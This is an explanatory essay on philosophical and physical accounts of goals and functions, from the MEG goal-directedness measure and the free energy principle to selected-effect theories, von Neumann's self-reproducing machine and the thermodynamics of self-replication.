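*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or the right end, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. A utility function expresses the supposed goal by assigning +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. MEG measures how much better this supposed goal predicts the mouse's moves than random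 guessing does.

A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it, so the supposed goal alone does not predict anything definite. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a model for every possible level of success. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour, as measured by entropy, that reaches the cheese a fraction *q* of the time. This keeps assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success to a minimum. Here the model is a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability *q*, whichever end the cheese is at.

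Suppose that the real mouse heads for the cheese with probability *p*. The model's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the move the mouse actually made:

*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

Random guessing gives each move a probability of 1/2, so its accuracy is log₂ (1/2) = −1. MEG is the model's accuracy minus this −1, for whichever *q* makes the result largest. The best *q* is equal to *p*, which gives

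MEG = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

When *p* = 0.9, the two logarithmic terms are −0.137 and −0.332, and MEG is about 0.53 bits. Other values of *p* give:

| Probability of heading for the cheese | MEG (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their own figures for probabilities of 1 and 0.8 are 0.69 and 0.19. The last two rows show that a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

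If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit. But if the cheese moves at random, the same mouse reaches it only half the time and scores 0. So when circumstances vary, the score reflects whether behaviour changes to suit them.

The general definition covers any number of decisions:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each option in each situation, and π′ ranges over the model policies. At each decision the system has information *s* and chooses *d* from *n* options. The sum is over decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Ten perfect two-way choices score 10 bits, ten times the score for one. The higher score means that an observer has more evidence of the goal, not that the system is ten times as devoted to it.

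If the goal is unknown, one can try many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this for simulated agents in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero for every goal they considered. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because reaching it was easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The policy's highest score over all goals stayed high, because the agent still headed for the nearest target squares.

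The measure does not distinguish a system's aims from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If the plankton in Wright's example avoided predators only by controlling the light around them, they would score at least as high for controlling the light as for avoiding predators, even if they were somehow thinking about the predators.

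The ball is also a problem. When placed in the middle of a track that tips left or right at random, it always rolls to the lower end. If its direction counts as the decision and the lower end as the goal, it scores 1 bit, like the perfect mouse. The calculation compares the goal description only with random guessing, whereas Dennett dismissed the lectern's supposed desire because a simpler description predicted just as much. MacDermott and colleagues cite an earlier method, by Laurent Orseau and others (2018), that does include a rival description, estimating the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". This is closer to Dennett's idea, but the result depends on how plausible one considers each description at the start.

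### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They support this with variations on the mouse and the cheese.

Some of the variations pose little difficulty for the measure. If the mouse falls into a black hole in the corridor whichever way it goes, every policy achieves the same utility, so the model policy is random guessing and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard say instead that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. A stone that wants cheese but cannot move also scores 0, because it has only one option at each step.

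The corridor with no cheese is more troubling. The score is again 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and they object that 0 is then the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. A score of 0 is reasonable if it means only that there is no evidence of a goal. But the mouse may be searching as hard as it can, like the cat at the empty hole. Its score in the empty corridor cannot show whether it is, so one has to put some cheese back and see what the mouse does.

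Their best argument is about how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food, or something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the corridor, "cheese" and "something yellow" both score 1 bit. An experimenter can separate them by using white cheese and painting one end of the corridor yellow at random. If the mouse still always heads for the cheese, "cheese" scores 1 bit and "something yellow" scores 0. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese now or would accept it tomorrow.

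This shows that a score is relative to a choice of variables and circumstances, but not that it is subjective. The distance to a town depends on where one measures from, but two people who start from the same place should get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the corridor, the options and the supposed goal will calculate the same MEG. They cannot calculate whether the mouse has a goal in general, without specifying these things. Rajcic and Søgaard are right about that, and it matters here because an intrinsic goal is supposed to belong to a system regardless of what anyone chooses to measure.

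In another of their examples, two mice compete for the cheese, and each has to guess what the other will do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. That limits what anyone can measure in practice, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured goal may still exist.

Looking inside a system may not settle how to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, which challenges Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed systems share an inner state representing the goal. The experiment is limited evidence, however, because the networks sorted data and did not act on anything, and reading raw weights is only one way to look for a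 representation.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a later measure by Tom Everitt, a co-author of the MEG paper, and colleagues (2025). It estimates a system's capabilities, then compares the system's performance with the best those capabilities allow. Unlike a low MEG score, this distinguishes a system that does not pursue a goal from one that tries and fails. The researcher still has to specify the goal.

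### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle gives a second account of goals based on models. Researchers who use it describe the system itself as if it had a model of its surroundings, whereas in MEG the model belongs to the observer.

The description begins with a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Once the state of the blanket is known, knowing more about the outside does not improve predictions about the inside, and vice versa. In a simplified bacterium, the blanket consists of the receptors, through which sugar affects the cell's inner chemistry, and the flagella, through which the inner chemistry affects where the cell goes.

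A generative model assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the observations they produce. For the bacterium, a hidden cause might be the direction of the sugar and an observation the activity of its receptors. The less probable an observation *o* is according to the model, the greater its surprisal, −log *p*(*o*). An observation with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Variational free energy is

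*F* = −log *p*(*o*) + *D*,

where *D* is never negative and measures how far the system's current estimate of the hidden causes is from the best estimate that the model allows. Free energy is therefore never less than surprisal. The system can reduce it by improving its estimate, which lowers *D*, or by acting so that it receives more probable observations. Goals enter through the second route. A fish's model gives a high probability to being in water, so a stranded fish reduces its free energy by getting back in.

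Defenders of the free energy principle grade kinds of goal-directedness by how far into the future a system's model extends. On their account, the weather and evolution reduce free energy only from moment to moment. A system with a deeper model can represent what would happen if it acted in different ways, and it chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. Its goal is a future state that it intends but may never reach. This explains well how a system can pursue something that is not there, since a cat can predict that waiting will produce a mouse when there is no mouse. More surprisingly, the account would rank a bacterium below a chess program that searches many moves ahead, because the bacterium compares the present sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago but does not compare possible routes. Planning depth measures how sophisticated the pursuit of a goal is, not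 whether the goal is the system's own.

The main objection is that the mathematics fits too many systems. Imagine a pendulum that draughts keep disturbing. If its angle *x* varies around the vertical in a bell curve with variance σ², the surprisal of any angle is *x*²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Surprisal is lowest when the pendulum hangs straight down, and gravity pulls it that way, so one can describe the pendulum as expecting to be vertical and acting to make this true. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on Kathryn Nave (2025) and on Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) to argue that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit descriptions of this kind. Such a description does not identify which systems produce their own boundaries, or which depend on what they do for their continued existence. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that finding a Markov blanket,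 which researchers draw in a statistical model, does not establish that there is a physical boundary in the world.

Defenders can accept that the description fits pendulums and candles, because they attribute goals in the fuller sense only to systems with deep models, and a pendulum does not compare possible futures. This answer works well for the pendulum but less well for the *Portia* spider, which follows a rule of thumb but takes detours that look like the product of a deep model. Classifying the spider correctly requires knowing whether the planning takes place in the animal or only in the model that predicts it, which experiments on its mechanism settled. The answer also does not address part of the critics' objection, since a chess program can have a deep model without producing its own boundary or having anything to lose.

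## Goals as products of past selection

A torpedo that follows a decoy takes the same path whether it is homing on ships or on sounds, so a model that predicts the path doesn't settle which one it is homing on. Knowing why the torpedo steers as it does may help. Its engineers kept the steering mechanism because turning towards a sound usually leads to a ship, so a turn towards a decoy is a mistake. Bacteria had no engineers, but those that drifted towards sugar presumably left more descendants than those that did not, which is partly why bacteria swim towards it today. On a historical account, the purpose of a trait or behaviour is the effect that explains why it exists.

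### Wright's formulas

Larry Wright, who used the chair and the plankton to separate functions from goals, gave a formula for each. In his 1973 definition, the function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z;
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

His formula for goals, which dates from 1972, has a similar structure. A system does B for the sake of G if:

- B tends to bring about G;
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

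The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith finds the function formula most striking for its simplicity, since definitions of function in the 1960s were at least six lines long.

Under the formula for goals, behavior is directed at a result if it tends to bring that result about and occurs for that reason. This excludes the ball in the bowl. Rolling tends to bring the ball to the bottom, but the ball rolls because the surface slopes, and it would set off in the same way if someone had cut a hole in the bottom. The formula includes the cat at the empty mouse hole, because the cat waits there on account of waiting's tendency to produce mice, even if this hole never yields one. The formula fits less well when someone tries to square the circle with ruler and compass, because the task is impossible and nothing they do tends to bring it about.

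The formula for functions is too broad. In an example Christopher Boorse published in 1976, a laboratory hose leaks, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and he was knocked out as a consequence of the leak. The leak meets both of the formula's conditions, but knocking out the scientist is not its function.

### Selected effects

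Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander restricted Wright's "because" to explanation by past selection. On their theory, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists now. For Millikan, a proper function of an organ or an instinct is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helps explain why they proliferated. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no function. The theory also avoids backward causation, because the effects of earlier hearts explain why a heart exists now.

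Zebra stripes, which some biologists think deter biting flies, illustrate this kind of explanation. Suppose that one zebra in a thousand has stripes, that foals resemble their parents, and that striped zebras leave 5 per cent more offspring because fewer flies bite them. The ratio of striped to plain zebras then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After 200 generations it has risen from 1:999 to about 17:1, so about 95 per cent of zebras have stripes. Without the effect on flies, the proportion would have stayed near one in a thousand. Stripes also please tourists, but that has not affected how many foals zebras leave.

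Selection can favor one effect over another even when the two always occur together. Every ancestral heart that pumped blood also made a thumping sound. Only the pumping kept the animal alive, so a silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as far.

The theory's greatest attraction is that it explains how a part can have a function it fails to perform. A baby's heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, because it grew under the influence of genes that were passed down because the hearts they helped to build in earlier generations pumped blood. Its function depends on this ancestry, not on anything it does now. On a rival theory by Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function on Cummins's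 view, and he rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. The historical theory also allows a part to have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because sperm exist today as a result of the few that succeeded.

The history of selection also narrows down what the cat at the hole is waiting for. Earlier cats left more kittens because some of their pounces caught food, not because they caught small moving things, so pouncing on a ball of wool is a mistake. But food led to survival and survival to kittens, and each of these effects helps explain why cats pounce. Similarly, if the plankton's ancestors avoided predators by keeping the light around them constant, then the constant light and the avoidance of predators are both selected effects. Wright called only the constant light their goal, but the history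 of selection does not show why, so a theory of functions needs something more to identify goals.

The definition does not require cells or DNA. It could apply to anything that is copied with variations, including clay and computer code, and to an artificial network if training is a kind of selection. But it depends on how a feature arose. Design in nature has sources other than selection, and a feature that arose from one of them has no function on this theory until selection begins to preserve it.

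### Learning and retention

Selection may also take place within a single lifetime. A rat in an unfamiliar cage runs, jumps and pulls a lever, and the lever releases a food pellet. From then on the rat pulls the lever more often. One correct explanation is that pulling it has brought food. Millikan and several others therefore held that trial and error gives behaviour new functions, including ones with no precedent in evolution. Millikan regarded each pull of the lever as a copy of earlier pulls.

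Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, suggests that the rat may simply keep one disposition and lose others, without copying anything. He concludes that copying is unnecessary. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever activity helped it reproduce or last better than the alternatives in a population. His main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses have no offspring, but developing brains keep some and lose others, depending on what each synapse does.

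Garson addresses people who already accept the selected-effect theory, usually because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why traits are there and allows for malfunction. These reasons all apply to retention. If a synapse has lasted because it carries signals from one eye to the visual cortex, that effect explains why it is there, and the synapse can later fail to produce it. Requiring offspring would then exclude synapses for no good reason.

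Millikan's derived functions are another way to give functions to new traits. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses the objection by Garson and Ulrich Krohs that Millikan's theory cannot do this. A chameleon on a background new to its species, for example, may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern derives its function from the mechanism that produces it, which spread because it hid chameleons. Similarly, a rat's learnt behaviour could derive its function from the rat's capacity to learn.

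The two approaches differ when an animal learns to do something that harms it. Rats will press a lever that stimulates their brains electrically, sometimes instead of eating. On Garson's theory, the function of the pressing is to produce the stimulation. If its function comes instead from what learning did for the rat's ancestors, the pressing fails to perform that function.

Neither approach identifies a rat's current goal. In Dickinson's test, one rat keeps pressing a lever when it no longer likes the food that pressing used to bring, and another stops. Both learnt to press because it brought them food, so the pressing has the same function in each, but only the rat that stops was pressing in order to get the food.

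### Crystals, rocks and minerals

In 1991 the philosopher Mark Bedau objected that natural selection could occur among clay crystals in a world without life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that clays evolve, and Richard Dawkins described how this might happen. A growing crystal repeats the flaws of the layer beneath, and a piece that breaks off can seed a new crystal with the same flaws. Suppose some flaws make the clay sticky enough to dam a stream. When the pool behind the dam dries out, the wind carries clay dust to other streams, where it seeds more sticky clay. Stickiness then meets the definition, because what it did for earlier crystals explains why it is common. But Bedau thinks nothing in this lifeless world has a purpose.

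A selectionist could add that only parts of living things have functions. Nguyen considers this change in *A Functional Naturalism*. It excludes the crystals if they are not alive, though Nguyen points out that Bedau later defended a view of life on which they are. With this change, however, selection no longer explains functions by itself. Nguyen and Bedau think the crystals lack a good of their own. Pumping is good for an animal with a heart, but nothing is good or bad for a crystal. If that is why the crystals have no functions, an account of functions has to explain what it is for something to benefit, which a history of copying does not do.

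Because Garson's theory does not require copying, it faces a simpler counterexample. Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so the rocks left on a beach are there because they are hard. To exclude them, Garson requires a population, which *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses that compete for the same target meet this condition, but rocks that the sea erodes separately do not.

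This condition may not exclude the beach. In Babcock's version of the example, waves grind the rocks together and the harder ones wear down the softer, so the rocks affect one another's chances of lasting. Bedau's crystals could also meet the condition, if two kinds of clay draw on the same dissolved minerals. The condition may also exclude too much. Babcock reports a reply by Bourrat (2021), who uses Darwin's example of plants at the edge of a desert. Two plants may be too far apart to compete, but a drought that kills only one of them still seems to be a case of selection. Garson has answered Bourrat that revising the meaning of "function" far enough makes it unclear whether the topic is still the same.

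Babcock argues from the history of minerals that non-living things have functions. In 2008 Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed that minerals have evolved. The dust from which the planets formed contained about a dozen minerals. Heat and water increased the number to about 250, which are found in meteorites, and the Earth now has roughly 5,000. Hazen and colleagues did not claim that this was Darwinian selection. Babcock adds that whether minerals persist and grow depends on how they respond to the temperature, pressure and chemistry around them. At 573 degrees Celsius, for example, quartz changes its crystal structure but remains quartz, while some other minerals break down. Babcock concludes that the change has a function for quartz. He thinks that functions come in degrees, and that even modest forms of selection like this one can yield fairly robust functions, though minerals have diversified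 far less than living things.

The geologist Minik Rosing objected to the idea of mineral evolution because minerals do not pass on information, so the same mineral forms again whenever the same conditions return. This is a serious problem for Babcock's conclusion. A quartz crystal formed today does not owe its existence to earlier quartz that survived heating, whereas today's hearts would not exist if earlier hearts had not pumped. Babcock can still appeal to retention, since a grain that has been through the heat still exists partly because its structure changed. On that account, though, the change has a function in the old grain but none in a newly formed grain beside it, even if the two are otherwise alike.

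### A being with no history

Donald Davidson raised the opposite problem in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends. His heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but no history of selection produced it. On the selected-effect theory, the heart therefore has no function, and if it stopped the next day it would not be malfunctioning.

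Many selectionists accept this result. Garson says the theory is best understood either as a definition like "water is H2O" or as an analysis of how modern biologists use the word "function". A liquid could look and taste like water without being water, and an organ could likewise resemble a heart without having a heart's function. Nguyen quotes Garson's remark that naturalists of this kind have little patience with counterexamples from science fiction.

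Nguyen therefore uses an example he expects to become real, the first living cell that chemists build from non-living molecules. He calls it Eve. One part of Eve stores information, another takes in and uses resources, and a third holds the cell together. By 2016 Steen Rasmussen's group had built chemical systems with most of the necessary abilities, though without DNA that copies itself. Eve would die if its metabolism failed, so Nguyen concludes that the metabolic part has a function without any natural selection. John Basl has replied to cases like this that selection does occur, because the designers select each part for what it does.

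To remove the designer's intention, Nguyen imagines Alice, who has already built hundreds of such cells. After a blow to the head, she confuses the metabolic part with the part that stores information, but her hands are as skilled as ever and she builds a working cell. Nobody intended its metabolic part to run the metabolism, but Nguyen thinks that this is still its function. The new cell has a history, however. Alice is repeating a procedure that she presumably kept because the earlier cells lived. A selectionist can say that the new part is a copy of earlier parts, which were copied because they ran a metabolism. Removing this history as well would require the cell to have come together by accident, which would make it another Swampman case.

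Nguyen assumes that exact physical duplicates must have the same functions, which is just what selectionists deny. Everyday examples support the selectionists. A perfectly forged banknote, for instance, is still a forgery even though it differs from a real one only in its origin.

A more practical objection is that history makes no difference to what a system does now. A bacterium that came together by chance this morning would swim towards sugar just as its evolved neighbour does. González de Prado and Saborido (2023) point out in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* that biologists often attribute purposes to study how present organisms work, regardless of how they evolved. A selectionist can reply that functions explain why animals have hearts at all, and that present workings do not show that a heart which cannot pump is supposed to. This is a good defence of a theory of functions,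 but it is less convincing for goals. A goal should help to explain what a system would do if circumstances changed, and the bacterium without a history would adjust its swimming in the same way as the evolved one.

### Regulation as a kind of selection

González de Prado and Saborido keep the idea that selection creates purposes, but find a further kind of selection inside the organism. They define selection as differential reinforcement, in which a process promotes or retains some things and inhibits others. Natural selection does this through differences in reproduction. They argue that regulation does it too, so anyone who thinks that natural selection creates purposes should think the same of regulation. Regulation in their sense requires a specialised part of the organism that responds to disturbances by changing what other parts do, and the rest of the organism has to sustain that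 part, so a tendency to return to equilibrium is not enough.

The simplest example is a bacterium's swimming. Its receptors respond to changes in sugar concentration, and a group of proteins links them to the flagella. When the concentration falls, the proteins reverse the flagella's rotation, which ends the straight run and makes the bacterium tumble. Runs towards the sugar last longer because they lead to more sugar. On this account, the purpose of the swimming is to reach more sugar, and that purpose comes from a history only seconds long.

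Blood sugar regulation works similarly, without any repetition of behaviour. When the level rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take up more glucose and the liver store it. When the level falls, the pancreas releases glucagon, which has the opposite effect. Blood sugar levels do not form a population in Garson's sense, but González de Prado and Saborido deny that selection requires one. An exam can select the only candidate for an award, because she would not have received the award if she had failed.

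The proposal excludes the ball, the beach rocks and the clay crystals, since none of them contains a regulator. It would presumably include Swampman, whose pancreas would start regulating his blood sugar almost at once. It may also explain why Wright was right about the plankton's goal. If a regulator in the plankton responds to light rather than predators, it reinforces movements for their effect on the light, whatever the evolutionary benefit of those movements.

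Regulation and natural selection can set conflicting purposes. González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria attracted to a new substance that does them no good. By the standard of regulation, the bacteria succeed when they reach it, and that standard is the better guide to where they will go. But it brings back the problem of the decoy, because the mechanism reinforces movement towards anything that triggers the receptors in the right way. A bacterium can therefore fail only by not reaching what attracts it, never by being attracted to the wrong thing. The attraction is a mistake only by the standard of natural selection, which depends on a longer history.

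A regulator also cannot malfunction by its own standard. González de Prado and Saborido acknowledge this, and reply that in complex organisms regulators often regulate one another. That helps in some cases, but when the pancreas produces little or no insulin in type 1 diabetes, it is malfunctioning whether or not anything else in the body regulates it. Natural selection explains why this is a malfunction, as it does for the heart that cannot pump.

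The thermostat raises a different difficulty, because its control of the heater looks like differential reinforcement. González de Prado and Saborido can exclude it by requiring a regulator to be part of a system that maintains itself, as organisms do, since a thermostat does not repair or rebuild its own parts. But this requirement comes from theories of how organisms are organised and does not follow from the idea of selection.

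## What logic and physics require of anything that reproduces itself

The selected-effect theory presupposes that organisms reproduce, because selection can spread a trait only among things that already do. Anything that reproduces itself must also meet certain requirements of logic and physics, whatever selection favours.

### Can selection explain reproduction?

In *Providence and Evil* (1977), the philosopher Peter Geach argued that one cannot explain reproduction by saying that creatures without it died out, because natural selection requires reproduction. *Life, Reproduction, and the Paradox of Evolution* (Feser 2025) revives the argument. Feser argues that biologists hoped natural selection would let them do without purposes, so if selection cannot explain reproduction, they have no grounds for denying that reproduction is irreducibly teleological. He adds that Millikan's theory of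 functions does not solve the problem, because it would explain reproduction by earlier reproduction.

In *Atheism and Theism*, a book-length debate with J. J. C. Smart, John Haldane argued against the idea that reproduction developed from something simpler. Even a "proto-replicator", he said, has to pass on its features, which requires channels for passing them on, and these channels are among the things that this development is supposed to produce. He also held that replicators differ from non-replicators in kind. Feser compares this to the difference between a polygon and a circle, since adding sides to a polygon never yields a circle. Smart answered that the first replicators were improbable but could have arisen given enough time. Feser objects that more time doesn't help if their arising is impossible in principle.

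But it doesn't seem impossible in principle. Each of the four kinds of unit in RNA tends to bind to one particular partner, so a strand can line up loose units into a complementary strand, which can then line up a copy of the original. This binding does what Haldane's channels are meant to do, and the units had this property before any strand copied itself. *Constructor theory of life* (Marletto, 2015) makes the more general point that the copying mechanism of crude replicators is implicit in the laws of physics.

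The polygon comparison is also doubtful, because replicators differ from other molecules only in degree. Suppose a molecule forms by chance once a day in a pool. When one copy is already present, another might form 1.01 times a day, or twice, or a thousand times. A molecule that forms at the last rate is clearly a replicator, while one that forms at the first rate hardly is. Self-replicating programs have also appeared in computer experiments without any selection for copying.

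Kreider (2025), in *There Is No Paradox of Evolution*, replies to Feser by separating replication, the making of a similar copy of anything, from reproduction, which only living things do. A document in a photocopier replicates but does not reproduce. Kreider imagines taking the simplest chain of molecules that copies itself and removing units until it no longer can. Putting the last unit back turns a chain that cannot copy itself into one that can, and only chemistry is involved. (He calls DNA a chain of amino acids when it is a chain of nucleotides, but his argument does not depend on this.) The first chain to copy itself did so for no purpose, but its descendants' copying has a function by Millikan's definition, because they exist as a result of earlier copying. Kreider therefore defines reproduction as replicability that selection has favoured.

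He also points out that selection never explains the first appearance of a trait. A mutation produced the first blue eyes, and nobody infers from this that blue eyes need a teleological explanation. The comparison is not exact, since that mutation occurred in a population that was already reproducing, but it shows that Feser needs the extra premise that nothing except selection could explain reproduction without appealing to purposes.

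Kreider accepts that selection does not explain the earliest replicators, and Feser accepts that some other process without purposes might explain them. Geach's premise therefore stands, but it shows only that the explanation has to come from something other than selection, and chemistry is the natural place to look.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Pairing works for a strand of RNA, but a bacterium has thousands of kinds of parts, and most of them do not attract copies of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a complicated machine could build another like itself from loose components. He published an outline of his answer in 1951, and a longer version appeared in 1966, after his death.

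The difficulty is that the machine seems to need a complete plan of itself. Suppose that its working parts take 1,000 instructions to describe. The offspring needs a plan as well if it is to reproduce in turn, so the plan would have to describe the plan. If each instruction takes one further instruction to describe, the length *L* of the plan has to satisfy

*L* = 1,000 + *L*,

which no finite length can do.

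Von Neumann's machine avoids this with four components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not of itself.

To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

1. The controller has the constructor follow the description, which produces a new constructor, copier and controller.
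2. The controller has the copier duplicate the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. The copier can copy the description without interpreting it, so the description need not mention itself, and 1,000 instructions are enough. The offspring is as complicated as its parent and can reproduce in the same way.

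Cells follow the design von Neumann outlined. Ribosomes build proteins according to the instructions in DNA, while other enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it codes for. His outline appeared two years before the discovery of DNA's structure, so he did not base it on these details of how cells work.

Because the machine both builds from its description and copies it, it passes on changes to the description but not changes to its other parts. If a gear in the parent wears down, the offspring still gets a good one, because the constructor works from the description. A change to the gear's description gives the offspring and its descendants a different gear. Some changes to the description add a part the parent lacked, so later machines can be more complicated than earlier ones. Selection can then act on these inherited differences.

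The argument applies to any material because it specifies only what each component does. Von Neumann proved that the design is consistent by working out the details for a cellular automaton, an imaginary grid of squares in which each square changes according to the states of its neighbours. But the inventor of a grid can choose its rules, and Marletto objects that the model cannot show whether the actual laws of physics allow such a machine.

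Not all reproduction requires von Neumann's design. Clay crystals pass on their flaws without containing a separate description of them. The design matters for systems that are too complicated to act as their own moulds or that must reproduce very accurately.

### Accurate copying without design in the laws

Some physicists doubted that the ordinary laws of physics allow accurate self-reproduction. In 1961 Eugene Wigner calculated that, of all the ways quantum mechanics would allow a system to change over time, a share close to zero would turn one highly specialised organism and its food into two organisms. He concluded that the laws would have to be tailored to living things. Marletto replies that the same calculation would exclude every specialised construction process, presumably including those in car factories. A type of interaction can be rare among the mathematical possibilities without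 having the design of anything built into it.

Her own argument uses constructor theory, which states physical laws as claims about which transformations are possible and which are not. She asks whether accurate self-reproduction is possible under "no-design laws". Under these laws, materials available in practically unlimited amounts, such as water, light and small organic molecules, can do only a few simple things, and those with limited accuracy. They also can never produce an accurate maker of anything complicated by acting on one another. Taken literally, this second condition would prevent life from arising out of ordinary chemistry. Her examples suggest that she means to exclude only direct formation, such as a bacterium assembling all at once in a pond.

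The argument then runs as follows:

1. The laws supply no ready-made builder of cells, so a cell has to be built in steps that ordinary chemistry can carry out.
2. Such steps, like joining one amino acid to another, are common to many products. Something else must determine which steps occur and in what order, and Marletto calls this the recipe.
3. All machinery wears out, so the system must make a new recipe and new machinery before the old ones fail. If making the recipe required another recipe, there would be an infinite regress. The system must therefore copy the recipe unit by unit, without interpreting it.
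4. Copying sometimes goes wrong, so high accuracy requires correction, and correction is possible only if the units are digital, meaning that they take separate values with gaps between them.

Gaps between valid instructions allow an organism to correct copying errors. Suppose that an organism stores an instruction as the length of a molecule, and that each copy is wrong by about 1 per cent at random. After 100 generations, the length will typically be off by about 10 per cent. The organism cannot detect this error if every length is a possible instruction. If only lengths of 1 and 2 count as instructions, it can treat 1.01 as 1 and restore the correct length each time it copies the molecule. The nucleotides of DNA are digital in the sense that they too have gaps between valid values.

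Marletto argues that accurate self-reproduction requires von Neumann's design, in which a replicator carries the recipe and a vehicle copies the recipe and uses it to build a new vehicle. An accurate replicator also needs a vehicle to keep being copied. This bears on Richard Dawkins's claim that only self-replicating coded information is fundamental to Darwinian life and that it did not have to be packaged into organisms.

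The proof assumes enough time and energy, and laws of physics that allow information media, which are physical systems whose states can be copied and exchanged for one another. For selection to begin, crude replicators must be able to arise by chance, in surroundings easy enough for each kind to leave at least one viable offspring on average. "Possible" means that the laws set no limit on accuracy short of perfection. The proof does not establish how likely life is to arise.

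Marletto assumes that a self-reproducer has only simple raw materials to work with. She considers this assumption safe because whatever is possible with raw materials alone is also possible when other organisms are around. That is a good reason to accept her claim that accurate self-reproduction is possible, but a weaker reason to accept that each accurate replicator needs its own vehicle. Some small viruses, such as parvoviruses, rely on the host cell's enzymes to copy their genes.

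Error correction also sets a standard of success: a copy is correct only if it matches the recipe. Any system that reproduces accurately by Marletto's method has this standard, whatever selection has favoured. But the standard applies only to copying. A harmful change that escapes correction once counts as correct from then on, and a system could meet the standard perfectly without having a goal such as finding food.

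### The heat released by a copy

Bacteria regularly divide in two, but nobody has seen one of the two turn back into the food that went into it. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, tried to derive a minimum cost of reproduction from this asymmetry. He started from a general result about systems in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. The more likely a microscopic process is than its exact reverse, the more it increases the entropy of the surroundings. For larger changes, such as one replicator becoming two, this relation gives a minimum:

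*Q*/*T* + Δ*S* ≥ *k* ln(*g*/*d*).

Here *Q* is the average heat released in making one copy, *T* is the temperature, Δ*S* is the change in entropy inside the system (including its food and waste), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Each replicator makes copies at the growth rate *g*, and a new copy reverts to the exact ingredients it came from at the rate *d*.

Suppose copying is a million times as fast as reverting. Since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, each copy must increase total entropy by at least 13.8 units of *k*. If the entropy inside the system does not change, the heat released is at least 13.8*kT*. If the internal entropy falls by 5 units, because the copy is more orderly than its ingredients, the minimum heat is 18.8*kT*. These amounts are small, since a cell dissipates about 20*kT* when it splits one molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier.

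The minimum is higher for a more durable copy, because *d* is smaller. Making *d* ten times smaller raises the minimum from 13.8 to 16.1 units. England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubled in number every hour in the laboratory. Assuming that the molecule lasts about four years, he calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases about 10. The same reaction with DNA, which is far more durable, would have to release at least 16, more than is available. He linked this result to the hypothesis that the first self-replicating molecules were RNA.

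England needed the probability that a new cell of the bacterium *E. coli* would turn back into food within one division time of 20 minutes. He assumed that this was less likely than the spontaneous breaking of all the links between amino acids in its proteins. There are about 1.6 billion of these links, and each lasts about 600 years. This gives a minimum of about 42*kT* of heat released per link. The measured heat is 220*kT* per link, less than six times the minimum.

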